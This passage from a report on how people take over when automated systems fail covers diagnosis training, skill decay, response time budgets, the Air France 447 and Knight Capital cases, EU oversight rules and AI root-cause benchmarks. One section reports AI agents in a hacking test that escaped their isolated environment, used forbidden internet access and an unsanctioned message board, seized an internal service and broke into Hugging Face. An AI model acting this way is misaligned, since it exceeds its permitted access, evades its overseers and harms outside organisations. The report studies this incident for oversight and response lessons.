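The two approaches are hard to separate completely. Shepherd's course taught how the plant worked before it taught the rules, because nobody can apply a rule about upstream symptoms without knowing which way the material flows. The experimenters called for more precise definitions of what each kind of training contains. Trainees could apply what they had learned to a rearranged plant. More important for takeover, both groups failed on unfamiliar types of fault, which had a different kind of cause.

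In another study, researchers trained people to begin fault-finding with the structure of the system. The trainees chose better instrument readings to examine before making a diagnosis, but their diagnoses were no more accurate. The researchers concluded that this strategy helps at the start of a search and that trainers need to combine it with knowledge for the later stages.

### Unpredictable pilot training

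Inside Science described a simulator experiment in which the Dutch researcher Annemarie Landman and her colleagues tested whether unpredictable practice prepares pilots better for surprises. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them. The researchers split the pilots into two groups of ten, mostly at random, but moved three of them to keep the groups balanced.

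Both groups practised the same kinds of engine and rudder failure over 14 short runs, which took about half an hour in total. Pilots in the predictable group knew in advance what would fail and how to respond, and they repeated each type of failure several times in a row. Those in the unpredictable group knew only that something would go wrong. Their type of failure changed every two runs, and the researchers also varied its timing, the side of the aircraft and the wind. These pilots generally took longer to identify a failure during practice.

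In the main test, the right engine gradually lost most of its power during take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. The pilots had practised each failure separately, but not the landing that the combination required. The aircraft pulls to one side when one engine produces more thrust than the other, and below about 80 knots its control surfaces are too weak to correct this. The pilot therefore had to land fast, or descend steeply with little power. Adding power to the good engine, a natural response to losing speed, made the aircraft pull harder to one side.

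Nine of the ten pilots in the unpredictable group landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the predictable group (p = 0.002). Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. The unpredictable group also used less power while slowing down to land and found the events easier to understand.

This small change in training made a large difference here, but not when the researchers tested the pilots on a fault unrelated to anything they had practised. The airspeed indicator gradually began to read too low, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they identified the problem, how surprised they were or how well they understood it. So the unpredictable practice seems to have given pilots a better understanding of how the aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, but there is no sign that it made them better at handling surprises in general. The researchers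 also tested everyone soon after the practice, so the experiment cannot show how long the advantage lasts.

Together with the chemical plant experiment, this suggests that trainers should vary the causes of faults as widely as possible, because practice on a few types of fault mostly helps with other faults that involve the same principles. For a training run, a varied set might include bad data, a numerical problem, a mistake in splitting the model between chips and a gamed reward, since each depends on a different part of the system model.

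Airlines can also teach pilots what to do in the first moments of a surprise. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple technique that the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR and the airline KLM developed for the European regulator. Another procedure has four steps: calm down, call out the basic flight readings, form a hypothesis about the problem, and make a plan and carry it out. Such a procedure is a rule for starting to reason, and it may keep a pilot from acting on the first familiar cue, but the hypothesis still has to come from the pilot's knowledge of the aircraft.

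### How often people need practice

People lose trained skills when they don't use them, but the rate is hard to establish. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results covering 8,719 people. Each result was the loss in performance, in standard deviations, between a test just after training and one after a period without practice.

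| Time without practice | Results | Average loss (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | 1.27 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.27 standard deviations would leave the average person performing about as well as someone who scored at the tenth percentile just after training. But the losses do not grow steadily over time, and are smaller after two months than after a week. The studies in each row tested different people on different tasks, which is a likelier explanation than improving memory. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, and half of them covered a week or less.

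Performance fell by an average of 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks, which include problem-solving and decision-making, and by 0.75 on physical tasks. It also fell much more when the final test took place under different conditions from the training (2.07 against 0.94), though only four results involved different conditions. This second difference is a reason to practise with the tools that people would have in a real takeover.

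Two meta-analyses disagree on whether people lose skill faster at fixed procedures than at open-ended work. Contrary to their expectation, Arthur and colleagues found a smaller loss for tasks with a fixed sequence, such as preflight checks, than for continuous tasks such as tracking and problem-solving. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found the opposite. Both found that skill fades faster when the work is more cognitively demanding.

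*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) gives a better basis for a training schedule because it combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and estimated how much skill people lose each month. Without practice, people lost half of what they had gained in training after about 6.5 months when tests measured accuracy, and after about 13 months when they measured speed.

If accuracy declines at a constant rate, people lose a tenth of their gain in about six weeks and a quarter in about 3.25 months. An organisation that could tolerate losing a quarter would need a practice session roughly every three months. But this review covered skills that involve some physical movement. In Arthur and colleagues' figures, the loss on cognitive tasks was about 1.5 times the loss on physical ones. If diagnosis fades 1.5 times as fast, people would lose a quarter of their gain in a little over two months and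 need about six sessions a year.

The calculation assumes that each session fully restores the skill, and neither review measured whether people could diagnose a novel failure, so six sessions a year is only a starting point. An organisation could find a better interval by testing its staff on unfamiliar faults at different times after training and seeing when their diagnoses get worse.

### Practice programmes in aviation, nuclear power and software

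In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly manually when conditions allow. In January 2016, the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often airline pilots did so, and had not ensured that airline training gave enough attention to manual flying. The alert may have had little effect on how often pilots flew manually, but nobody could be sure without records.

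US rules have since required airlines to train pilots in several manual tasks in a simulator, including flying without reliable airspeed readings. The requirement addresses a real weakness, because the pilots in Casner's study coped badly with this fault. But once pilots have rehearsed it, they expect it and know how to respond. The training makes them safer if that fault occurs, but it doesn't give them practice in diagnosis.

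Nuclear operators have stricter obligations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires them to follow a continuous requalification programme, in cycles of no more than two years, with a written examination and an annual operating test. To keep a licence active, an operator must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Operators stay familiar with the plant's normal state through these shifts and practise handling abnormal states in a simulator.

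This programme's effect on safety is hard to measure because every licensed operator takes part, so there is no comparison group. A pass shows that an operator can handle the scenarios the examiners chose, but it is weaker evidence that the operator could handle an event no examiner has thought of.

Software companies can practise on the real system. Netflix built a tool called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off servers in its live service during working hours. Google runs company-wide exercises in which staff cause or simulate failures. Its reliability engineers also role-play past incidents, with one person describing the symptoms and another deciding what to check.

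These exercises train people to different degrees. Switching off a server mainly tests whether the software recovers by itself. If it does, the company learns that its automation works, but its engineers get no practice in diagnosis. Role-play is closer to the exercises in chemical plants, because the person playing the responder sees only the information they ask for. Much of the support for both comes from the companies' own experience. A company that fixes the weaknesses it finds will have fewer outages even if its engineers diagnose no better than before.

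Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to keep operators alert by making the automation itself fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. An AI company can avoid this by announcing that it holds drills and running them on a copy of the system. For example, it could start a small training run with the seed error from SmolLM3 and ask engineers who don't know about the error why the model is learning slowly. It could also reuse its own past failures for as long as it kept hiring people who had not seen them.

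### Regular work without AI

Engineers and doctors who normally use AI can also practise by regularly working without it. None of the colonoscopy and programming studies discussed earlier tested whether scheduled practice without AI preserves skill. A proper trial would randomly assign some engineers to regular sessions without AI, then have all the engineers diagnose an unfamiliar fault without it.

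The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in finding errors, so an AI company would probably gain more from having engineers practise debugging without AI than from having them write routine code without it. This may be hard to enforce, since some people in the pilot studies used AI when they were not supposed to.

Practice may not require removing AI for the whole task. An engineer could write down a diagnosis and the evidence for it before looking at the AI's. This takes less time than a day without AI, and the engineer gets immediate feedback. A doctor could likewise search a section of bowel before turning on the AI tool to see what it marks. Both methods would need testing, because someone who expects help in a few minutes may not try as hard as someone who has to finish alone.

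### The costs of practice

The most obvious drawback of practice without AI is lost output. Suppose an engineer works without AI one day in ten, and AI normally doubles the engineer's output. Ten days with AI produce as much work as 20 days without it. With one practice day, the total falls to 19, a loss of 5%. If AI multiplies output by five, the total falls from 50 to 46, a loss of 8%. The percentage lost can never exceed the 10% of time set aside, but the work lost on each practice day rises from one day's unaided work to four.

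Good automation therefore increases the output lost to practice just as takeovers become rarer. A manager who cuts the practice day gains output at once and may see no harm for years. The harm would appear only in a failure that nobody could diagnose, and by then the manager may have moved on.

Shepherd observed that a company rarely buys more than one simulator, and that engineers and managers also want to use it to study the plant. Trainees typically got classroom lessons and then a short session on the simulator, and that session had to cover every stage of learning. He recommended teaching the method first with simple exercises, so that trainees could spend their limited simulator time practising it. AI companies could similarly save money by using records of old runs for most exercises, and paying for new runs only when engineers need to try an action and see what happens.

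Drills also lose value when people know what is coming. Inside Science reported that pilots in simulator training can often guess what will happen because the sessions follow a pattern, partly because regulators want standardised tests that hold every pilot to the same standard. An organisation can keep a standard test for qualification and use varied, unannounced faults for practice, where it does not matter if one person gets a harder problem than another.

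Fixed minimums, like the nuclear operators' quarterly shifts, protect practice from year-to-year pressure to cut it. But people can easily meet them without learning anything. An operator can spend seven shifts watching a plant run normally, and an engineer can spend a practice day on work that requires no diagnosis. For takeover, it would be more useful to require each person to try to diagnose a set number of unfamiliar faults, with a record of what they checked and where their reasoning went wrong.

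## When people have time to take over, and when they do not

Someone who has practised diagnosis still needs time to use it. After a failure begins, people have to notice it, grasp what state the system is in, diagnose the cause and act. They must finish all four before serious harm occurs, so a takeover has a time budget:

*time to notice + time to grasp + time to diagnose + time to act < time before serious harm*

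A person who can safely stop the system may not need to diagnose the failure, but repairing the system usually requires a diagnosis. An AI system that suggests a diagnosis might also save time.

Operators start losing time to respond when the failure begins, which may be long before anyone notices it. In the earlier example of a slowly leaking tank, an operator who noticed the inlet valve opening could have had more than six hours to respond, but one who watched only the level would have had less than two and a half.

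Averages can make a time budget look safer than it is. Suppose the four stages take 20 minutes in total on average, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes, and harm occurs after 30 minutes. The average takeover finishes with ten minutes to spare, but if the times follow a bell curve, about one takeover in ten takes more than 30 minutes.

### Bainbridge's rule for each speed of failure

Bainbridge matched the fallback to how fast the failure develops and how costly it is to shut the process down.

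| Situation | Her recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Shutdown is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can run for several minutes while someone works out what is happening | Let a person shut it down |
| The failure is too fast for that, but takes longer than a few seconds | Have a person buy time with a thoroughly practised response |
| The response needs more actions than a person can carry out in time | Automate some of them and leave the rest to a highly practised operator |
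| The failure takes only a few seconds and gives no warning | Provide a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |
| No reliable automatic response is possible, and the cost of failure is unacceptable | Do not build the process |

Some processes, such as an aircraft in flight, have no off switch, so a person or a machine has to stabilise them instead.

Novel failures make two of these recommendations harder to follow. Bainbridge wrote that practised responses require designers to understand failures well enough to be sure they have covered every category, and a novel failure may belong to a category nobody considered. The practised response therefore has to be one that helps whatever the cause, such as holding an aircraft's pitch and engine power steady, or disconnecting a computer system from the network. An automatic response has the same problem if it depends on recognising particular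 faults. A broken constraint is a better trigger because it can reveal faults nobody listed.

### How quickly drivers take over

Drivers of partly automated cars may have only seconds to respond. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured from the moment the car signalled the driver to take over, or a critical event began, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 91 metres in 2.72 seconds.

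Some of the studies compared the same task under two conditions:

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| A hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 seconds |
| A request to take over instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
| A second takeover instead of a first | −1.00 second |

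Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time, so these times partly reflect how urgent they thought the situation was. In one study, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues wanted future research to separate drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so. The improvement on the second attempt is less reassuring, because a driver's first takeover may be in a real emergency.

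Martens and Zhang (2020) warned in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that these figures are averages, so individual drivers could have taken much longer. Collisions come from the slow takeovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Eriksson and Stanton that non-urgent takeovers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reports evidence that takeover times on the road can differ substantially from those in simulators.

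A driver may touch the brake before understanding the situation, so takeover time is only part of the time the driver needs. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise judged anything under 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. These figures apply to people who already know how to drive and can usually see the problem through the windscreen. By contrast, the manual operators Bainbridge described wanted 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for a plant that was working normally.

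### Operator-action periods in nuclear plants

When nuclear designers analyse an accident, they often assume that operators will do nothing useful for a set period after it begins. Operators may act sooner, but automatic systems must be able to keep the plant safe without them during that period. German safety standards set the period at 30 minutes. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to cope with the accidents in its design analysis for 72 hours without operator action, using natural forces such as gravity to move cooling water.

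This practice makes the time budget a design requirement that the designers must meet before anyone runs the plant. But the analysis covers only accidents that the designers have considered, and the 30 minutes is a convention, not a measurement of how long people take to diagnose a novel failure. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a valve that had stuck open for more than two hours until someone closed the backup valve.

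The waiting period also does not prevent people from making things worse. Emergency water injection started automatically at Three Mile Island, but the operators misdiagnosed the problem and reduced the flow within minutes.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals probably blocked its airspeed probes. The readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), a summary of the French accident investigators' findings, adds that the captain had left the cockpit and two copilots were at the controls. The aircraft fell from about 38,000 feet into the Atlantic in under four minutes, killing all 228 people on board (Karp, *Final AF 447 crash report reiterates speed sensor problems*, 2012).

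The copilots noticed the problem at once because an alarm sounded when the autopilot disconnected. Designers had foreseen unreliable airspeed readings, and the standard response was to hold a known pitch and engine power while working out which instruments to trust. This is the kind of practised response that Bainbridge thought could give operators more time. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to provide enough lift.

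The crew now had a second problem to diagnose. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* quotes the investigators' conclusion that, within a minute of the disconnection, failed attempts to understand the situation and a breakdown in teamwork had made each other worse until the crew suffered a "total loss of cognitive control". No cockpit instrument directly showed the angle at which the wings met the air. The stall warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed became very low and could start again when a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action.

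Recovering from a stall takes height, so the crew had to start some time before impact. The last recorded rate of descent was 10,912 feet per minute. At that rate, a recovery that needed 10,000 feet would have had to begin at least 55 seconds before the aircraft reached the sea. The crew still had a few minutes in which the right action could have saved the aircraft.

Flying's *The Final Chapter* describes a crew that did not recognise that the airspeed system had failed and then did not diagnose the stall. More time would have helped only if they had abandoned their wrong explanations. A designer therefore cannot assume that people will succeed just because they have more time than the average diagnosis takes, since some will not reach the right diagnosis at all.

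### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out the causes in its 2013 order against the firm. Staff had installed new trading software on seven servers but missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated an old, unused function. When customers' orders with this setting reached the eighth server, they activated the old function, which kept buying and selling without registering that the orders were already complete.

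Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

During the emergency, staff restored the old software on the seven servers where the new version was working. This made the failure worse, because incoming orders still had the setting, which now activated the old function on all eight servers. Undoing a recent change is often a good response to an unfamiliar outage, but only someone who knew what the setting had meant years earlier could have foreseen the harm here.

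The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so staff could not avoid harm by meeting a single deadline. If they had taken two minutes to notice the problem, three to understand it and five to stop all trading, their response would have been fast, but Knight would still have lost about $100 million at that average rate.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much faster. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unintended trades, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. By the end, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others. At the average rate, these trades would have passed $2 million within a second. The limit would have worked even if no person or machine had understood the old function.

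### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following timeline.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed, understood or did |
| --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
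| 27 June | After an alert, responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking test. On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service, and shut the service down |
| 6–7 July | Staff finished adding protections and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not detect it |
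| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the breach and blocked the tests completely |
| 23–29 July | Staff shut down the unreleased models behind most of the activity, finding one remaining version on the 29th |

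OpenAI's staff had far more time than a pilot or a trader. The intrusion began two weeks after the alert of 27 June. The responders had noticed unexpected behaviour, knew which test it came from and could have stopped it, but they did not grasp how serious it was. In early July, OpenAI's leaders in charge of detection and response did not know about the message board, although one of the company's teams had seen it in May. Knowing about it could have shortened the diagnosis.

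Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. The company accepts that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some early signals. But stopping the test on 27 June would not have been enough by itself, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. OpenAI would have had to keep such tests paused until it understood the behaviour. It closed one route out in early July, but the agents found another within days.

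The takeover on 19 July came too late to protect Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR did not know why so many ended then, so there is no evidence that anyone stopped them because of the attack. METR did not investigate OpenAI's response, so the timeline above depends largely on the company's own account.

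The agents also produced more material than a person could have followed. About 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need 194 hours to read them all, but the agents posted them in about 125. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

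OpenAI now plans to define in advance which behaviours require escalation, how staff should respond and who can pause or end a run. If getting around a network restriction always meant stopping the test, on-call staff would not have to judge in the middle of the night how serious it was. A rule would replace part of the knowledge-based decision, which should save time as long as the behaviour is one that was defined in advance.

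### Whether to rely on people

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded from the available research that people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies require. He argued that the policies also make faulty systems look acceptable and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for them. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

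Green wrote mainly about algorithms that help officials make decisions, such as scores predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. An official with such a score may have hours to think, so his argument doesn't depend on a shortage of time. The problem is worse when time is short. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and that official frameworks give little attention to whether an overseer can do what is required at each decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

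One alternative is to stop the system automatically and let people diagnose it afterwards. Strauch notes that Bainbridge proposed this for process plants where a shutdown would not damage the system or make it unstable. Many AI training runs meet this condition, because engineers can save a checkpoint and resume later. At the rental price of about $2 per chip-hour implied by the DeepSeek-V3 figures, pausing a run on 10,000 chips costs about $20,000 an hour. A hundred one-hour false alarms would cost about $2 million, which would be worth accepting if the automatic stop also prevented one failure that would cost more. This estimate leaves out delays and staff time, and frequent false alarms might tempt managers to turn off the automatic stop.

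The case for an automatic stop is weaker when people depend on the system. Switching off an AI system that helps run a hospital or a power grid may cause harm, so the designer has to provide a simpler system or a manual method as a backup. An automatic stop also has to detect the failure. It would not have caught SmolLM3's seed error unless someone had thought to compare the run with an earlier model.

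Researchers in resilience engineering, who study how organisations cope with the unexpected, object that arguments like Green's concentrate on when people fail. People also rescue systems from failures that automation cannot handle, and most of these rescues attract little attention. SNAFUcatchers, for example, judge that most large internet services would soon fail without their engineers, and Hollnagel and Dekker point out that people fill the gaps in a design.

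In 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 broke apart soon after the aircraft left Singapore, damaging wiring, fuel lines and hydraulics. The crew kept the aircraft in a holding pattern and spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings and checking what still worked, then landed safely. Automation could not have made all these judgements, and an automatic shutdown was impossible. There were five pilots in the cockpit, and they had time to reason because the aircraft could still fly.

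People can also succeed in much less time if they do not need long to work out what is wrong. In 2009, the crew of US Airways flight 1549 landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after birds disabled both engines. They had roughly as much time as the crew of Air France 447, but they knew almost immediately that the engines had lost power and that they had to find somewhere to land.

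Rescues like these show that human takeover can work, but nobody has a full count of the attempts, so we don't know how often it does. There is still a case for automatic shutdown when harm occurs within seconds, as Bainbridge recognised. The resilience argument is strongest for systems that remain stable long enough for several people to compare what they know. It is a reason to design systems that stay safe for longer after a failure, so that people have a chance to help.

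### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires designers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Gaube and colleagues say it is meant to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. The article's main requirements cover each stage of a takeover but set no time limit.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Stage of the time budget | What the designer still has to establish |
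| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor the system and detect anomalies | Notice | How long a failure can go undetected |
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and interpret its output | Grasp and diagnose | How long this takes when the failure is novel |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Act | Whether the output will already have caused harm |
| Interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state | Act | Whether a safe state exists and how quickly the system can reach it |

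The three cases suggest how a system could have the right controls and still not give people enough time to take over. A stop button at Knight would have limited the losses, but only after someone realised they should press it. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but chose not to. On Air France 447, the pilots had full manual control, and there was nothing they could safely switch off.

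Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and in proportion to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it. A regulator could reasonably read this more strictly and conclude that oversight is not effective if harm occurs before a trained person can respond. The designer would then have to slow the system down, add an automatic safeguard or keep the system off the market, much as Bainbridge recommended. But the Article does not make this explicit, so a company could also argue that a trained overseer, a clear display and a stop button are enough.

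A regulator could settle whether people have time to take over by asking the company for measurements. The company would estimate how soon each serious kind of failure could cause harm, then time trained overseers as they dealt with unfamiliar faults in realistic conditions. It would have to use the slowest responses instead of the average, and count anyone who never reached a safe action as a failure. Nobody knows beforehand how fast a novel failure will cause harm, so for these the company could work out the fastest serious harm that the system's permissions allow. A trading system that can place $2 million of orders in a second needs an automatic limit, whatever the fault.

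Article 14 would probably not have applied to OpenAI's hacking tests, even in Europe, because the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market. The same exemption would cover much of the work an AI system does when it designs or runs training inside a company. Developers would have to set time budgets for that work themselves, or wait for other rules to require them.

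## Using AI systems to diagnose failures of AI-built systems

A person who takes over from a failed AI system could ask another AI system what went wrong. This might speed up the diagnosis, because an AI system can read evidence much faster than people. METR's investigators relied on AI agents for this reason when they studied the Hugging Face intrusion. But the person taking over still has to judge whether the explanation is right.

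Long before language models existed, engineers built programs that diagnose faults by reasoning from a model of how a system should work. Such a program can justify every step of its diagnosis, as long as that model is correct.

### Diagnosis from first principles

Randall Davis, Raymond Reiter, and the team of Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams developed model-based diagnosis in the 1980s. The program doesn't need a list of known faults, because it predicts a system's behaviour from a description of what each part does and how the parts connect, then compares that prediction with the observed behaviour.

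The standard example is a circuit of three multipliers (M1, M2 and M3) and two adders (A1 and A2).

| Part | Inputs | Predicted output | Observed output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | 3 and 2 | 6 | Not measured |
| M2 | 2 and 3 | 6 | Not measured |
| M3 | 2 and 3 | 6 | Not measured |
| A1 | The outputs of M1 and M2 | 12 | 10 |
| A2 | The outputs of M2 and M3 | 12 | 12 |

If M1, M2 and A1 were all working, A1 would output 12. It outputs 10, so at least one of the three is faulty. A set of parts that cannot all be working is called a conflict.

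The correct output of A2 leads to another conflict. If A2 and M3 are working, the number that A2 receives from M2 must be 12 − 6 = 6. A1 receives the same number, so if M1 and A1 are working too, A1 should output 6 + 6 = 12. Therefore M1, M3, A1 and A2 cannot all be working.

A diagnosis must include at least one part from every conflict. The program looks for sets that do this and from which it cannot drop any part without missing a conflict, and there are four of them.

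| Faulty parts | How they would explain the outputs |
| --- | --- |
| M1 | M1 outputs 4 instead of 6 |
| A1 | A1 outputs 10 although its inputs add up to 12 |
| M2 and M3 | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8, so the errors cancel out at A2 |
| M2 and A2 | M2 outputs 4, and A2 outputs 12 although its inputs add up to 10 |

A fault in M2 alone is not a diagnosis, because it would also make A2's output wrong. If each part independently has a 1% chance of failing, each single fault is about a hundred times as likely as each pair. De Kleer and Williams' program used such probabilities to choose the next measurement. Measuring M1's output would be sensible here. If it is 4, M1 is faulty, and that fault explains all the observations. If it is 6, A1 becomes the most likely fault.

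Every step relies on the wiring diagram and on knowing that a multiplier multiplies. Davis studied a fault in which stray solder joins two wires that should be separate. All the parts still work, so a program that assumes the diagram is correct will identify a healthy part as faulty or find no explanation.

Engineers can describe much of a training run in this way, but the description may itself contain the fault. In the SmolLM3 run, both chips executed the software correctly. A diagnostic program that used this software as its model would have predicted the matching random seeds, observed them and found no conflict.

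Nobody has the description of a learned model that the method needs. An engineer can see that an answer is flattery, but no specification gives each layer's correct output for that question, so the engineer cannot use the bad answer to identify a set of layers that must include a faulty one.

### How language-model agents diagnose

Agents based on language models can start diagnosing a failure without a complete model of the system. An agent reads alerts, logs, metrics and code, proposes several possible causes, and runs queries or tests to choose between them. It relies on general knowledge from its training and on whatever information the company provides about its systems.

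*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that Meta uses on its computing infrastructure. A lead agent plans the investigation and gives separate questions to worker agents. It marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and links it to the evidence. Another agent checks the conclusion against this record. Engineers decide what to do to the live service.

Diviner also distinguishes a search that found nothing from a search that failed. A query for error messages that runs properly and returns none is evidence against an error. If the query times out, the software records it as failed, and the agent cannot count it as a sign that the server is healthy.

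Much of Diviner's knowledge comes from past incidents. In one recurring type of incident, servers started rejecting requests, and the cause could be an upstream service, a software change, a traffic test or incompatible requests. Experts wrote down the checks that distinguish these causes. After several rounds of revision, Diviner could isolate an upstream source within minutes. In Rasmussen's terms, these checks are rules for an anticipated failure, although the agent can change its plan when the evidence does not fit.

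Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the incidents that Meta scored, and pointed in a useful direction in 60%. Its accuracy depended on the type of fault.

| Type of cause | Exact cause | Useful direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure, hardware and network | 55% | 65% |
| Code changes and defects | 40% | 54% |
| Publishing and updating AI models | 38% | 46% |
| Memory leaks and exhausted resources | 30% | 45% |
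| Experiments on the live service | 25% | 36% |

An AI judge assigned these scores by comparing each investigation with the engineers' reviewed findings, and two experts checked a sample. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to missing evidence. For example, the agent often lacked records connecting a particular model version to its effects on users. Better records could therefore improve the results as much as a better agent.

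### Benchmarks for software faults

The OpenRCA benchmark (Xu et al., 2025) gives an agent the records from a 30-minute period in which a system failed. Depending on the case, the agent must name the faulty component, the type of fault, the time it began, or a combination of these. It gets full credit only if every requested answer is right, with the time correct to within a minute. In the original paper, the best model solved 11.34% of cases. LLM Stats, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%.

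In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) tested whether agents fail for lack of a good procedure or for lack of knowledge about the system. They gave an agent the same evidence with and without rules for telling faults apart. An AI system had derived these rules from the agent's failures on a similar deployment. On a deployment that was not used to derive them, the rules raised the share of fully correct answers from 14.10% to 35.90%. Removing a general five-step reasoning procedure did not reduce the score and may have improved it.

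This supports Bainbridge's view that diagnosis depends on knowledge of the particular process. But the two deployments had the same layout and types of fault, so the rules show only that agents can learn to recognise known faults.

*OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether agents can trace how a fault spread. On average, 11 leading models identified the exact set of causes in 20.7% of cases. They named at least one correct service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5% of all cases. About a fifth of the answers that named a correct service therefore lacked a sound explanation.

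Agents appear much better on another benchmark, RCABench. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agent frameworks, the software that gives a model its tools and directs its search. With the same Qwen model, the frameworks found a faulty service in 42.6% to 79.6% of 500 cases. One framework reached 90.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. RCABench counts an answer as correct if it names any one of the true causes, whereas the 20.7% on OpenRCA 2.0 counts only answers that named the complete set.

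Agents that named the right service still often got the path of the failure wrong. Lu and colleagues scored the links that each agent drew between services. If a fault spread through four links, an agent that drew four links and got two right would score 0.5 out of 1. Even among diagnoses that named the right service, no framework averaged more than 0.67.

In *ITBench*, Jha et al. test AI agents on failures in Kubernetes, software that manages programs across many servers. At the benchmark's launch, agents resolved only 11.4% of the reliability scenarios. A successor from Artificial Analysis and IBM, *ITBench-AA* (2026), requires agents to identify the smallest set of root causes, and in May 2026 every leading model scored below 50%. According to ConfigDeck, an agent earns credit only if it finds all the true causes, and naming wrong ones lowers its score. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*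 describes the benchmark's 59 incidents as human-written and based on real events. In one, seven alerts reported high error rates because a human error had taken servers offline.

These scores may soon be out of date, because the best result on OpenRCA rose quickly. A higher score would still not show that agents can diagnose novel failures. Researchers can score a diagnosis only if they know the cause, so they mostly use faults they have introduced themselves or that somebody has already explained. AIOpsLab, a Microsoft framework, also introduces faults deliberately, but it separately tests whether an agent can detect, locate, explain and repair them. This is useful because an agent may repair a service without explaining what was wrong.

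### Benchmarks for failures of AI agents

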